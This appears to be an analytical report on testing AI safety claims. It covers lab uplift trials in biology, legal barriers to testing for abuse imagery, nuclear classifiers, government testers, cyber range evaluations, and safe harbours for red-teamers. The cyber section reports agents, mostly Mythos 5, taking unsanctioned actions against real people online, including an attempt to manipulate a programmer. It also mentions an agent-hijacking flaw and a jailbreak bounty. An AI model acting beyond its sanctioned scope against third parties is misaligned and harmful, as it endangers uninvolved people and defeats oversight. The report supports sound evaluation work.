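A "wet lab" is a laboratory where people handle cells, chemicals and other physical samples. Último Segundo reports that in 2024 Anthropic ran an experiment with basic biological procedures and found no evidence that Claude improved people's performance.

In a pilot published in December 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience to make common bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The paper also gives inconsistent totals for the internet-only group after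 a second attempt (two successes by one count, three by another), a discrepancy that matters because each person is a fifth of the group.

The task was also too easy to reveal differences in performance, partly because staff helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on how uplift happens and give up on statistical significance. Their observations support part of this advice. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. But observation alone cannot show whether uplift exceeds a limit that a developer has promised to respect.

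*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory.

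Participants received a goal for each task but no procedure or teacher, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The five tasks modelled the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The first was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and then produce a harmless virus. The last was to measure RNA.

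| Result | Models and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Estimated effect on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

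The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the group with models completed each step except the final one of molecular cloning. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that access to models helped people get further. The result for regular attenders is less reliable than its P value suggests, because it leaves out people who stopped coming and is one of several comparisons.

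The trial requires fewer assumptions than the other proxies because participants had to get procedures to work by hand. It still left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the stages into one project. An attacker would also have to do these things, but might have more than eight weeks and a stronger motive than hourly pay and a completion bonus.

### Between "no uplift" and "large uplift"

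In the main result, four people with models completed the sequence, compared with five without. Two more successes among those with models would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, but the actual rates were far lower. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the sequence.

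The researchers also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent chance that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62. If 20 per cent of beginners complete a task with the internet alone, about 28 per cent would complete it with an AI model, though the 95 per cent range runs from 15 to 52 per cent.

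The range includes a doubling, no effect, and slightly worse performance with access to a model, so it supports neither "no uplift" nor "large uplift". The statistical model gives a probability of 85.5 per cent that the multiplier is above 1, but only about 2.5 per cent that it is above 2.62. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against, say, a fivefold effect on each task for beginners like these using these models.

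The study's statistical model estimates a multiplier of 1.32 for success on the whole core sequence, again with a wide range, from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would suggest that models nearly triple success on the three core tasks together, but that calculation assumes the tasks are independent. They are not, because capable participants tend to pass several.

Whether the trial supports a developer's commitment depends on how much uplift counts as "significant", and commitments usually lack a numerical threshold. The 2025 models would probably have stayed below a threshold of tripling a beginner's success rate on a typical task, but the trial can't show whether they would have stayed below a 50% increase.

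How much any laboratory result should change an estimate of real danger is also a matter of judgement. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, put this question to 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent.

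Respondents also estimated the chance that human action, accidental or deliberate, would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Learning the trial's results lowered their median estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When they supposed that a future trial had found a fivefold uplift, with success rates of 25 versus 5 per cent, the median was 0.7 per cent. These estimates are opinions, and the virologists' poor predictions are a reason to be cautious about them. Still, the estimates suggest that informed people consider the trial relevant to the threat while allowing for a wide gap between the two.

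### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

The results differ partly because the papers use different measures. The 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues is a ratio of odds, while the 1.42 from Hong and colleagues is a ratio of success rates. With a starting accuracy of 5 per cent, the interval around 4.16 converts to a success-rate ratio of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, and its lower end falls just inside the laboratory trial's range. The two studies still suggest different effect sizes, and they differ in several other ways.

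| | Zhang and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 10 | 153 |
| Work | Questions, coding and design on a computer | One laboratory procedure | Five laboratory tasks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on a task | About three days | Eight weeks |
| Models | Several, mostly from 2025 | o1 | Several from mid-2025 |
| Success with models | Just over 17% of answers | 3 of 5 on first attempt | 5.2% completed the core sequence |
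| Success without | About 5% of answers | 1 of 5 on first attempt | 6.6% completed the core sequence |

The most obvious explanation is that the tasks differ. A benchmark question requires only a correct answer, but in a laboratory someone must then do the work. Both groups in the eight-week trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how a healthy cell culture looks or how to hold an instrument.

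The choice of models explains much less of the difference. Participants in both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and the laboratory group had versions without safety classifiers, so neither weaker models nor stricter filters can account for the smaller effect in the laboratory study. The Los Alamos pilot is harder to compare because it used an older model.

Skill at prompting probably mattered in both studies. Participants in the laboratory trial had only a four-hour introduction to AI tools, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask about a failing experiment. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so prompting more evidently did not mean prompting better. Since novices in the computer-based study also did worse than the models alone, poor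 prompting may have lowered the results of both studies without explaining why they differed.

Beginners also struggled to recognise bad advice. During the cloning task, models frequently proposed the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

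### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as the feel of a technique or a sense of why an experiment failed. Sceptics of AI-related biological risk argue that beginners lack it and that a chatbot cannot supply it. If they are right, models could outperform virologists on every written test and still give beginners little practical help.

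Brent and McKelvey challenge this argument by citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to document the steps for producing contagious viruses. They think these cases show that the elements of success in a technical project can be put into words, and that a model can therefore supply them. But one man's success doesn't show how many others would fail, and chemistry may be a poor guide to work with living cells. The later laboratory trial also casts some doubt on their conclusion, because about 95 per cent of participants with model access did not finish the core sequence, even though the models were newer than those Brent and McKelvey had questioned. Brent and McKelvey could reply that they were writing about motivated users, and that eight weeks of paid sessions do not test motivation.

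In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. They group the skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it. Following a procedure reliably and recognising common failures take weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science awarded in the United States in 2022 as evidence that basic competence is common. But most of those graduates had teachers, so the figure is evidence that people can learn the skills, not that they can learn them alone.

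Hong and colleagues' results partly support each side. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a teacher, even though it had seemed likely to depend on unwritten skill. Far more people failed at cloning, which involves more planning on a computer.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Of the 60 people with models who requested cloning materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA, and then used the wrong ones. According to the reanalysis, only 29 people began their last attempt with the right pieces and a method that could work. The 12 successes are 41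 per cent of that group, compared with 21 per cent of the 56.

So some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness were due to bad advice, which a better model could correct. The 41 per cent completion rate may overstate how well beginners do, because those who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. Even among these 29, 17 did not complete the task. The trial therefore supports neither the view that practical skill is an insurmountable barrier nor the view that it hardly matters. Rodriguez and colleagues claim only that it was not the sole obstacle.

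### Epoch AI's criticism of company tests

In June 2025, before the laboratory trial, Ho and Berg concluded that developers' biological evaluations did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make weapons. The evaluations could not rule out the danger either, so Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its stronger protections that spring.

Much of the trouble was missing detail. In Anthropic's planning trial, the internet group scored 25 per cent, and the company's threshold for significant additional risk appeared to be five times that, or 125 per cent. Without knowing whether scores could exceed 100 per cent, a reader couldn't tell whether any model could reach the threshold. The range of a scale is hardly a detail that developers need to withhold to avoid helping an attacker. Ho and Berg found nothing published about biological evaluations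 by four of the eight companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

They also named two obstacles that company tests barely measured: physical skill, and access to a laboratory and its supplies. Hong and colleagues have since tested much of the first, but not the second, because their participants used a laboratory that someone else had equipped. People who worry about AI-assisted weapons reasonably reply that many people already have access to such facilities. But this changes the claim being tested, because someone with a laboratory job is seldom a complete novice and would be better at spotting a model's mistakes. According to METR, trials of whether models help teams of experts would be considerably harder to design, since experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

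### Why trial results go out of date

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after their last session. There were four frontier model launches during the eight-week trial alone, according to a METR post by one of the trial's senior authors. Participants could use new models as they came out, but they had GPT-5 for only about the last twelve sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only about the last five. The results therefore reflect a changing mix of models, most of which developers soon replaced.

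Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A trial on this scale cannot fit into that time, since it occupied a team of four for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which falls between METR's estimates for two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Skilled organisers are scarcer than money. Once a trial has recruited its participants, adding another model is straightforward.

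METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for each release in between. An evaluator would know how much uplift accompanied a given set of scores at the last trial, and could judge a new model by how far its scores had moved. The benchmarks must be hard enough to separate the models, because if an old and a new model both score close to the maximum, the evaluator learns little about which would be more useful in a laboratory. The plan also depends on being able to reverse a release. A company can tighten the filters on a model it hosts if a later trial finds uplift, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

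A finding of little uplift goes out of date faster than a finding of substantial uplift, which remains a warning about later models because they are usually more capable. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in the 2025 conversations, and that they cope much better with badly written prompts. This is evidence that the advice has improved, but only another trial could show how many more beginners would succeed with it. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected a modest change. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. Most of them had overestimated the result of the first trial.

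The results for the internet group should stay useful longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what beginners could do in a laboratory without AI. Evaluators testing newer models now have a measured baseline to compare against, as long as they use the same tasks and recruit similar participants.

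## Tests that ethics or law forbid, and who may run them

Researchers could run laboratory trials of weapons uplift because beginners can practise many of the skills on harmless materials. Other safety claims are harder to test lawfully. A tester who gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material may be committing a crime. Tests of nuclear weapons uplift need a judge who knows state secrets, and a test of hacking ability can affect companies that never agreed to take part. Few people are allowed to run these tests, so the public has to rely on what they report.

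### Image models and child sexual abuse material

If a developer claims that its image model cannot produce child sexual abuse material, a single such image would refute the claim. But in the UK, creating or possessing one is a crime, even if AI generated it. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that the law blocked companies from testing for this material, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed.

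American testers face a similar problem. A federal obscenity statute, section 1466A, expressly covers computer-generated images of minors. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that the image must also meet the legal standard for obscenity, but that the law makes no exception merely because no real child exists. Even a test that produces no image may carry some risk. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks US states to clarify when an attempt is an offence and to protect good-faith work to prevent abuse imagery. If a request can count as an attempt, testers cannot safely collect even refusals, which are the evidence that a safeguard works.

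The legal substitutes are weak. A tester could check whether the model blocks adult pornography, but this would show only that some filter works, not that it would stop abuse imagery. With the developer's help, she could compare the training images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, many abuse images come from open-source models whose training data included pictures of real abuse. But clean training data would not prove the claim, because image models can combine things that appeared only separately in their training data. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises testers to imitate real offenders while staying within the law, but a tester cannot fully do both for this material.

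Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to create a safe harbour that legally protects people who test models responsibly. In an opinion piece summarised by Newser, she compares AI testers with security researchers, whom the US Justice Department did not protect until 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a security researcher can usually demonstrate a flaw without creating anything illegal to own, while a successful test of an image model produces illegal pictures that could leak. An offender might also try to use the safe harbour by claiming to have been testing.

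### The UK scheme for authorised testers

The UK chose to approve testers in advance. In November 2025, ministers announced that they would designate AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the charity Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and has them removed. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) adds that these testers could also check for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. A group of experts would help design safeguards against leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing. Later that month, a minister promised the House of Lords that authorisation would be "subject to rigorous conditions", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

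The bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the testing provisions took effect on June 29. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* only empowers the Secretary of State to create a defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve. The minister must then authorise individual testers. The Secretary of State does not appear to have made any regulations yet, so testers still lack the protection announced in 2025.

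The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, impose fees to cover the government's costs, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Ministers can authorise a tester without a vote in Parliament. In its memorandum, the government justifies this by the need to replace testers quickly and avoid gaps in testing.

The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting or possessing an image generator designed for child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The UK government's factsheet on the Act (2026) says that it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. But an evaluator might fine-tune an ordinary model to find out how easily an offender could do the same, and the offence's wording could cover that work. Parliament anticipated this problem by including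 the offence among those for which regulations can provide a defence.

Once the scheme is running, an authorised tester could look for a counterexample and count failures, as with any other safeguard. But section 111 does not require developers to submit their models or testers to publish their results. A developer could be authorised to test its own model and then announce that it had passed. The public would learn more if ministers made it a condition that testers publish the model version, the number of attempts and the number of failures. These details would not help an offender much.

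Authorisation in advance gives testers legal certainty, but it lets the government decide who may run tests. A good-faith defence would also cover researchers without government approval, although they might have to prove their good faith in court. The case for prior approval is strong for tests involving images of child abuse, because the material is harmful in itself, but weaker for tests that produce only a refusal or a wrong answer.

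### Nuclear weapons and secret knowledge

Claims about nuclear weapons are hard to test because the correct answers are secret. If a model gives an uncleared evaluator an alarming answer about weapon design, she may be unable to check whether it is right, and an official who knows cannot tell her.

Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile. The agency had been assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into concerning and harmless ones. Government experts gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that they could share, and Anthropic built the classifier from it. On a few hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught about 95 per cent of those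 related to weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic summarised the result as 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary testing.

The public learned that the classifier existed, how the partners had built it and roughly how it scored. Outsiders could not check the warning signs, the prompts or the experts' judgement of which prompts were dangerous. The published score also shows only that the filter could recognise dangerous conversations in a test, not how much the model knew about building a weapon. The agency's secret assessments were meant to measure that knowledge.

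The sample was also small. If 100 of the prompts were harmless, for example, a result with no false alarms would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. Someone trying to misuse the model could also try repeatedly. If the classifier missed 5 per cent of harmful prompts, twenty independent attempts would give him a 64 per cent chance of getting past it at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may close his account before the twentieth, so this only illustrates how a good score on single prompts can overstate protection against a persistent user.

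The agency still contributes people who can recognise a dangerous answer, which Anthropic could not provide alone. It also has less commercial reason to approve a model. Without revealing secrets, it could publish its own statement of which model version it tested, how long it had, and whether the model exceeded a risk level fixed in advance. Readers would still have to trust the agency, but they would no longer depend on the developer's summary.

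### Government institutes as testers

Biological and cyber safeguards involve fewer state secrets, but government testers have some of the same advantages. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic says that governments have distinctive knowledge of attackers' plans and intentions. The company also says that pre-release testing by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) improved its understanding of biological risk.

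In September 2025, OpenAI described how this worked. The UK institute had access to helpful-only models and unreleased versions of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It attacked the safeguards and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a way of hijacking the agent, these flaws could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

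This is good evidence that outside testers can find faults that a company's own staff missed. It is weaker evidence about the safeguards after the repairs, because a list of fixed faults does not show how hard the testers looked for others or how many attacks failed. The public also learned the results from the company whose product had the faults.

The institutes depend on developers' consent too. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Anthropic did not give the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. *OpenAI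 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. However, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that this access rests on voluntary agreements, and Narayan warned against assuming that any arrangement with a foreign supplier is permanent. Later that month the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Without such a power, a government can have the expertise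 and legal authority to run a test but no access to the model. So an institute may not have tested a particular model even if its developer says that the institute tests its models.

### Cyber tests that reached third parties

Cyber evaluations usually take place on a range, an imitation of a company's network that an AI agent can attack without harming anyone. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran an evaluation that failed to keep the agents inside the range. According to the institute, it set agents a security challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

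iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the tests covered seven models and two ranges, and that Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real programmer. For both models involved, the testers had switched off the developers' classifiers. The institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), says that the attempts failed and that, as far as it knows, nobody suffered harm.

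Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent. The runs were divided among seven models, and one model was responsible for most of the actions, so this figure is not a failure rate for any one model. It also doesn't measure how the models behave as products, with their classifiers on. The incident still disproves any claim that these models never act outside their instructions.

OpenAI's disclosure that its models had breached Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic found that its models had reached the internet and compromised the infrastructure of three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner about internet access, not a deliberate attempt by the models to escape.

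That explanation blames the people who set up the test, but it does not make the test much safer. The organisations would have been no better off if the models had planned their escape. Two firms sharing an evaluation can each assume that the other has closed the connection, so a written agreement should make one person responsible for checking that it is closed before each run. That person should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, because a network diagram shows only what its designers intended.

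Instructing the agent not to connect to outside systems is not enough, because the test may be partly about whether it follows instructions. The network should block outside connections by default. This matters most when testers switch off a model's safeguards, because they are removing one layer of protection while encouraging the model to attack. If a test needs some internet access, testers can allow a short list of addresses and stop the run automatically if the agent tries any other.

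Someone also has to watch the test while it runs. The UK institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but that hour does not include the time before anyone noticed the unsanctioned activity, which took place during an evaluation that ran from July 25 to 28. Evaluators should report both how long an incident went unnoticed and how long it took to contain once discovered.

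An agent isolated from the internet cannot look up documentation or download tools, so it may perform worse than an attacker's agent would. Evaluators can reduce this gap by copying reference material and software onto the range. They may still underestimate the model somewhat and should say so in their report, but making the test more realistic does not justify experimenting on strangers.

Consent does not solve the problem either, because a developer can let testers attack only its own model, and a company only its own network. Neither can consent for a programmer who maintains software that the agent finds online. Testers cannot ask everyone on the internet for permission, so they have to keep the agents away from people who have not given it. When that fails, they owe those people a prompt warning, with enough detail for them to check their systems.

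### Duties to trial participants

People who join an uplift trial can at least consent to it, but their consent is meaningful only if they know beforehand what the trial is about. In Anthropic's trials of planning for biological weapons, some participants used a version of Claude without safeguards, which the company says it gives only to trusted parties in limited cases. Participants in such a trial should be able to leave without losing the pay they have earned. The organisers should also promise to protect their names, because a leaked file could identify someone as the author of a weapons plan without explaining why she wrote it.

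Small trials make confidentiality harder. Anthropic's laboratory pilot in 2024 had only eight participants, and colleagues could probably identify them from a table of individual results. The Los Alamos pilot recruited ten of the laboratory's own employees, who may find it harder than outsiders to refuse its requests. Payment can also weaken consent. A bonus for finishing, such as the one in the eight-week laboratory trial, improves the data by keeping people from dropping out, but it also gives participants who have become uncomfortable a reason to stay.

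In the United States, federally funded research on people normally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants against the benefits. Under federal rules, these boards should not treat the possible long-term effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, as risks. A board can therefore approve a study that treats its participants acceptably without anyone having assessed whether the study could help someone build a weapon.

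Organisers need a separate review for the risk that participants in an uplift trial will misuse what they learn. Someone who spends weeks learning laboratory techniques keeps those skills afterwards, and a more realistic trial teaches more of what an attacker would need. Harmless materials keep the sessions safe but do not remove this risk. Organisers can screen applicants, divide dangerous sequences of work among different people, and collect written plans at the end. However, screening and dividing the work make participants less like the lone attacker the trial is meant to represent.

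Professional testers also need protection, because looking at abuse images can cause lasting distress. The UK government included researchers' wellbeing in its expert group's remit for this reason. Automated tools can sort most of the output, but a person has to check a sample because grading errors would distort the failure rate.

### The hazard of publishing results

Publishing a test can be dangerous even when running it is safe. Any dangerous answers the test produced are hazardous in themselves, and a working jailbreak lets readers obtain more of them. Even a summary can help an attacker if it reveals which subject a filter covers badly. Anthropic's account of its planning trials therefore gives participants' scores and the number of critical failures in their plans, but not the plans.

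Most of the details a reader needs to judge a test reveal little about how to build a weapon. They include the model version, the number of attempts and successes, the graders' qualifications and the threshold for concern. Developers sometimes withhold these details too, and outsiders then cannot tell whether a company is protecting the public or avoiding embarrassment.

An evaluator can split her findings into two documents. The public one contains the claim, an outline of the method, the counts and the conclusion. The private one contains the prompts and answers, and goes only to the developer and a few vetted readers, such as a government institute, who publicly confirm that it supports the public one. Nobody else can repeat the test, but this is better than asking the public to trust the evaluator alone.

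Delaying publication can reduce some hazards. An evaluator can report a jailbreak privately, wait for the developer to block it, and then publish. But attacks developed on one model often work on others, so she may have to warn several companies before publishing. If the model's weights can be downloaded, waiting may achieve very little, because the developer can't repair the copies that people already have. Delay also doesn't make it safe to publish a recipe for a weapon, which remains dangerous after the developer improves the model's filter.

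Publication can also spoil the test. If questions and answers appear online, developers may collect them with other training data, and later models may score well from memory. Evaluators who want to reuse a test have to keep some questions private, even if those questions contain nothing dangerous.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

Independent researchers who avoid all these hazards can still break a contract. AI companies' usage policies generally prohibit requests for a range of harmful outputs, including many that are legal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) explains that breaking a usage policy also breaks the terms of service, and that the company can respond by closing the account or taking legal action. The company's monitoring system can't easily distinguish a researcher who sends hundreds of questions about pathogens from the malicious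 user she is imitating.

Closing a researcher's account also weakens her evidence. If the company closes it after 200 clean answers instead of the planned 3,000, her upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. A researcher who fears a ban may choose milder prompts, which make the model look safer than it is.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also protects them from losing their accounts. To distinguish researchers from people misusing the model, the company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for them, and give suspended researchers a fair appeal. They argue that companies' own researcher-access programmes are an inadequate substitute, because the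 company chooses the participants and may favour those unlikely to criticise it.

One objection to a safe harbour is that malicious users would also call themselves researchers. Vetting by a third party reduces this risk, but it brings back a gatekeeper and may exclude people without a university post. A safe harbour can leave the product as it is, filters included, and change only what happens to people who test it openly and report what they find. This makes it much less risky than handing out a helpful-only model.

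Researchers have gained only partial protection since then. In 2024 the US Copyright Office clarified how section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical locks, applies to research on AI trustworthiness. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, welcomes this as confirmation that such research techniques do not violate the ban. But the Librarian of Congress did not grant the new exemption researchers requested, and the clarification does not affect contracts.

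| Protection | What it covers | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy, 2022 | Federal charges for good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law | Lawsuits by companies, account closures, abuse imagery |
| US Copyright Office clarification, 2024 | The ban on bypassing technical locks | Other laws, breach of contract, account closures |
| UK Crime and Policing Act, section 111 | Listed offences involving abuse, intimate or extreme images, once regulations exist | Anyone whom ministers have not authorised, and tests for weapons or cyberattacks |
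| A developer's own safe harbour | Lawsuits by that developer and, if it promises this, account closures | Criminal charges and claims by third parties |

None of these would protect a researcher from every consequence of testing a public model. A company cannot waive the criminal law or excuse damage to somebody else's computers, so its safe harbour would not make it legal to generate abuse images, for example. The law is also uncertain for researchers who publish their own models. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) argues that they, like companies, can face legal risk if others use a model to create abuse material.

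### Confidentiality in bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find flaws and gives them permission to look, under rules the company sets. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single jailbreak that made ChatGPT Agent answer all ten of its biological safety questions. Applicants needed the company's approval, and a non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

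The prompts and answers should be kept secret, since a jailbreak of this kind would help an attacker. But the agreement also covered the findings, so a tester who succeeded could have known that a safeguard had failed and been unable to say so. If a company publishes nothing about a bounty, outsiders cannot tell whether any attack succeeded or, if one did, whether the company fixed the fault.

A company that wanted its bounty to count as evidence could keep control of the dangerous details but let testers state, after a fixed period such as 90 days, that they had found a flaw, how serious it was and whether the company had fixed it. The company could also publish how many people took part and how long they spent. Readers could then tell whether a prize went unclaimed because hundreds of skilled people had failed to break the safeguard or because hardly anyone had tried.

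## Checking commitments against public documents

Anyone can compare a developer's promises with what it publishes. Doing so needs no authorisation and endangers nobody. It can also address claims about internal process and security that querying a model could not settle. The main weakness is that the developer wrote most of the evidence.

### A scorecard for the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the eight White House commitments. Seven companies signed first, eight joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

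The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a passage from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions, on secure storage, detection of insider threats and limits on staff access. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what the passage described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

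In Wang and colleagues' study, two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, justifying each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3 per cent, and Apple the lowest, 13.3 per cent. The average was 53 per cent. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators in this area. The paper is inconsistent about the 17 per cent average, which its results section gives as 22.9 per cent. The difference comes from Palantir, which appears among the zeros in the text but has full marks in a table of scores.

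### What a score can show

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Adobe, for instance, said it red-teamed its image model internally, but received no point for this because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them.

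The more often companies that keep a promise say so publicly, the more suspicious an auditor should be of silence. Suppose half of all companies protect their weights properly, and the other half neither do so nor claim to. If 70 per cent of the careful companies describe their practices, a silent company has a 23 per cent chance of being careful. If only 10 per cent do, the chance is 47 per cent, close to the original 50, so silence is almost no evidence either way.

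A company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves, but a bug bounty works only if outsiders know about it. A zero for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, which eight companies received, is therefore probably stronger evidence of a broken promise than a zero for security. The need for secrecy doesn't excuse every gap in security reporting, though. A thief would learn little from confirmation that a company has an insider-threat programme. Each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose as much.

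High scores can also be misleading. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks for watermarking, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92 per cent. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a safety forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

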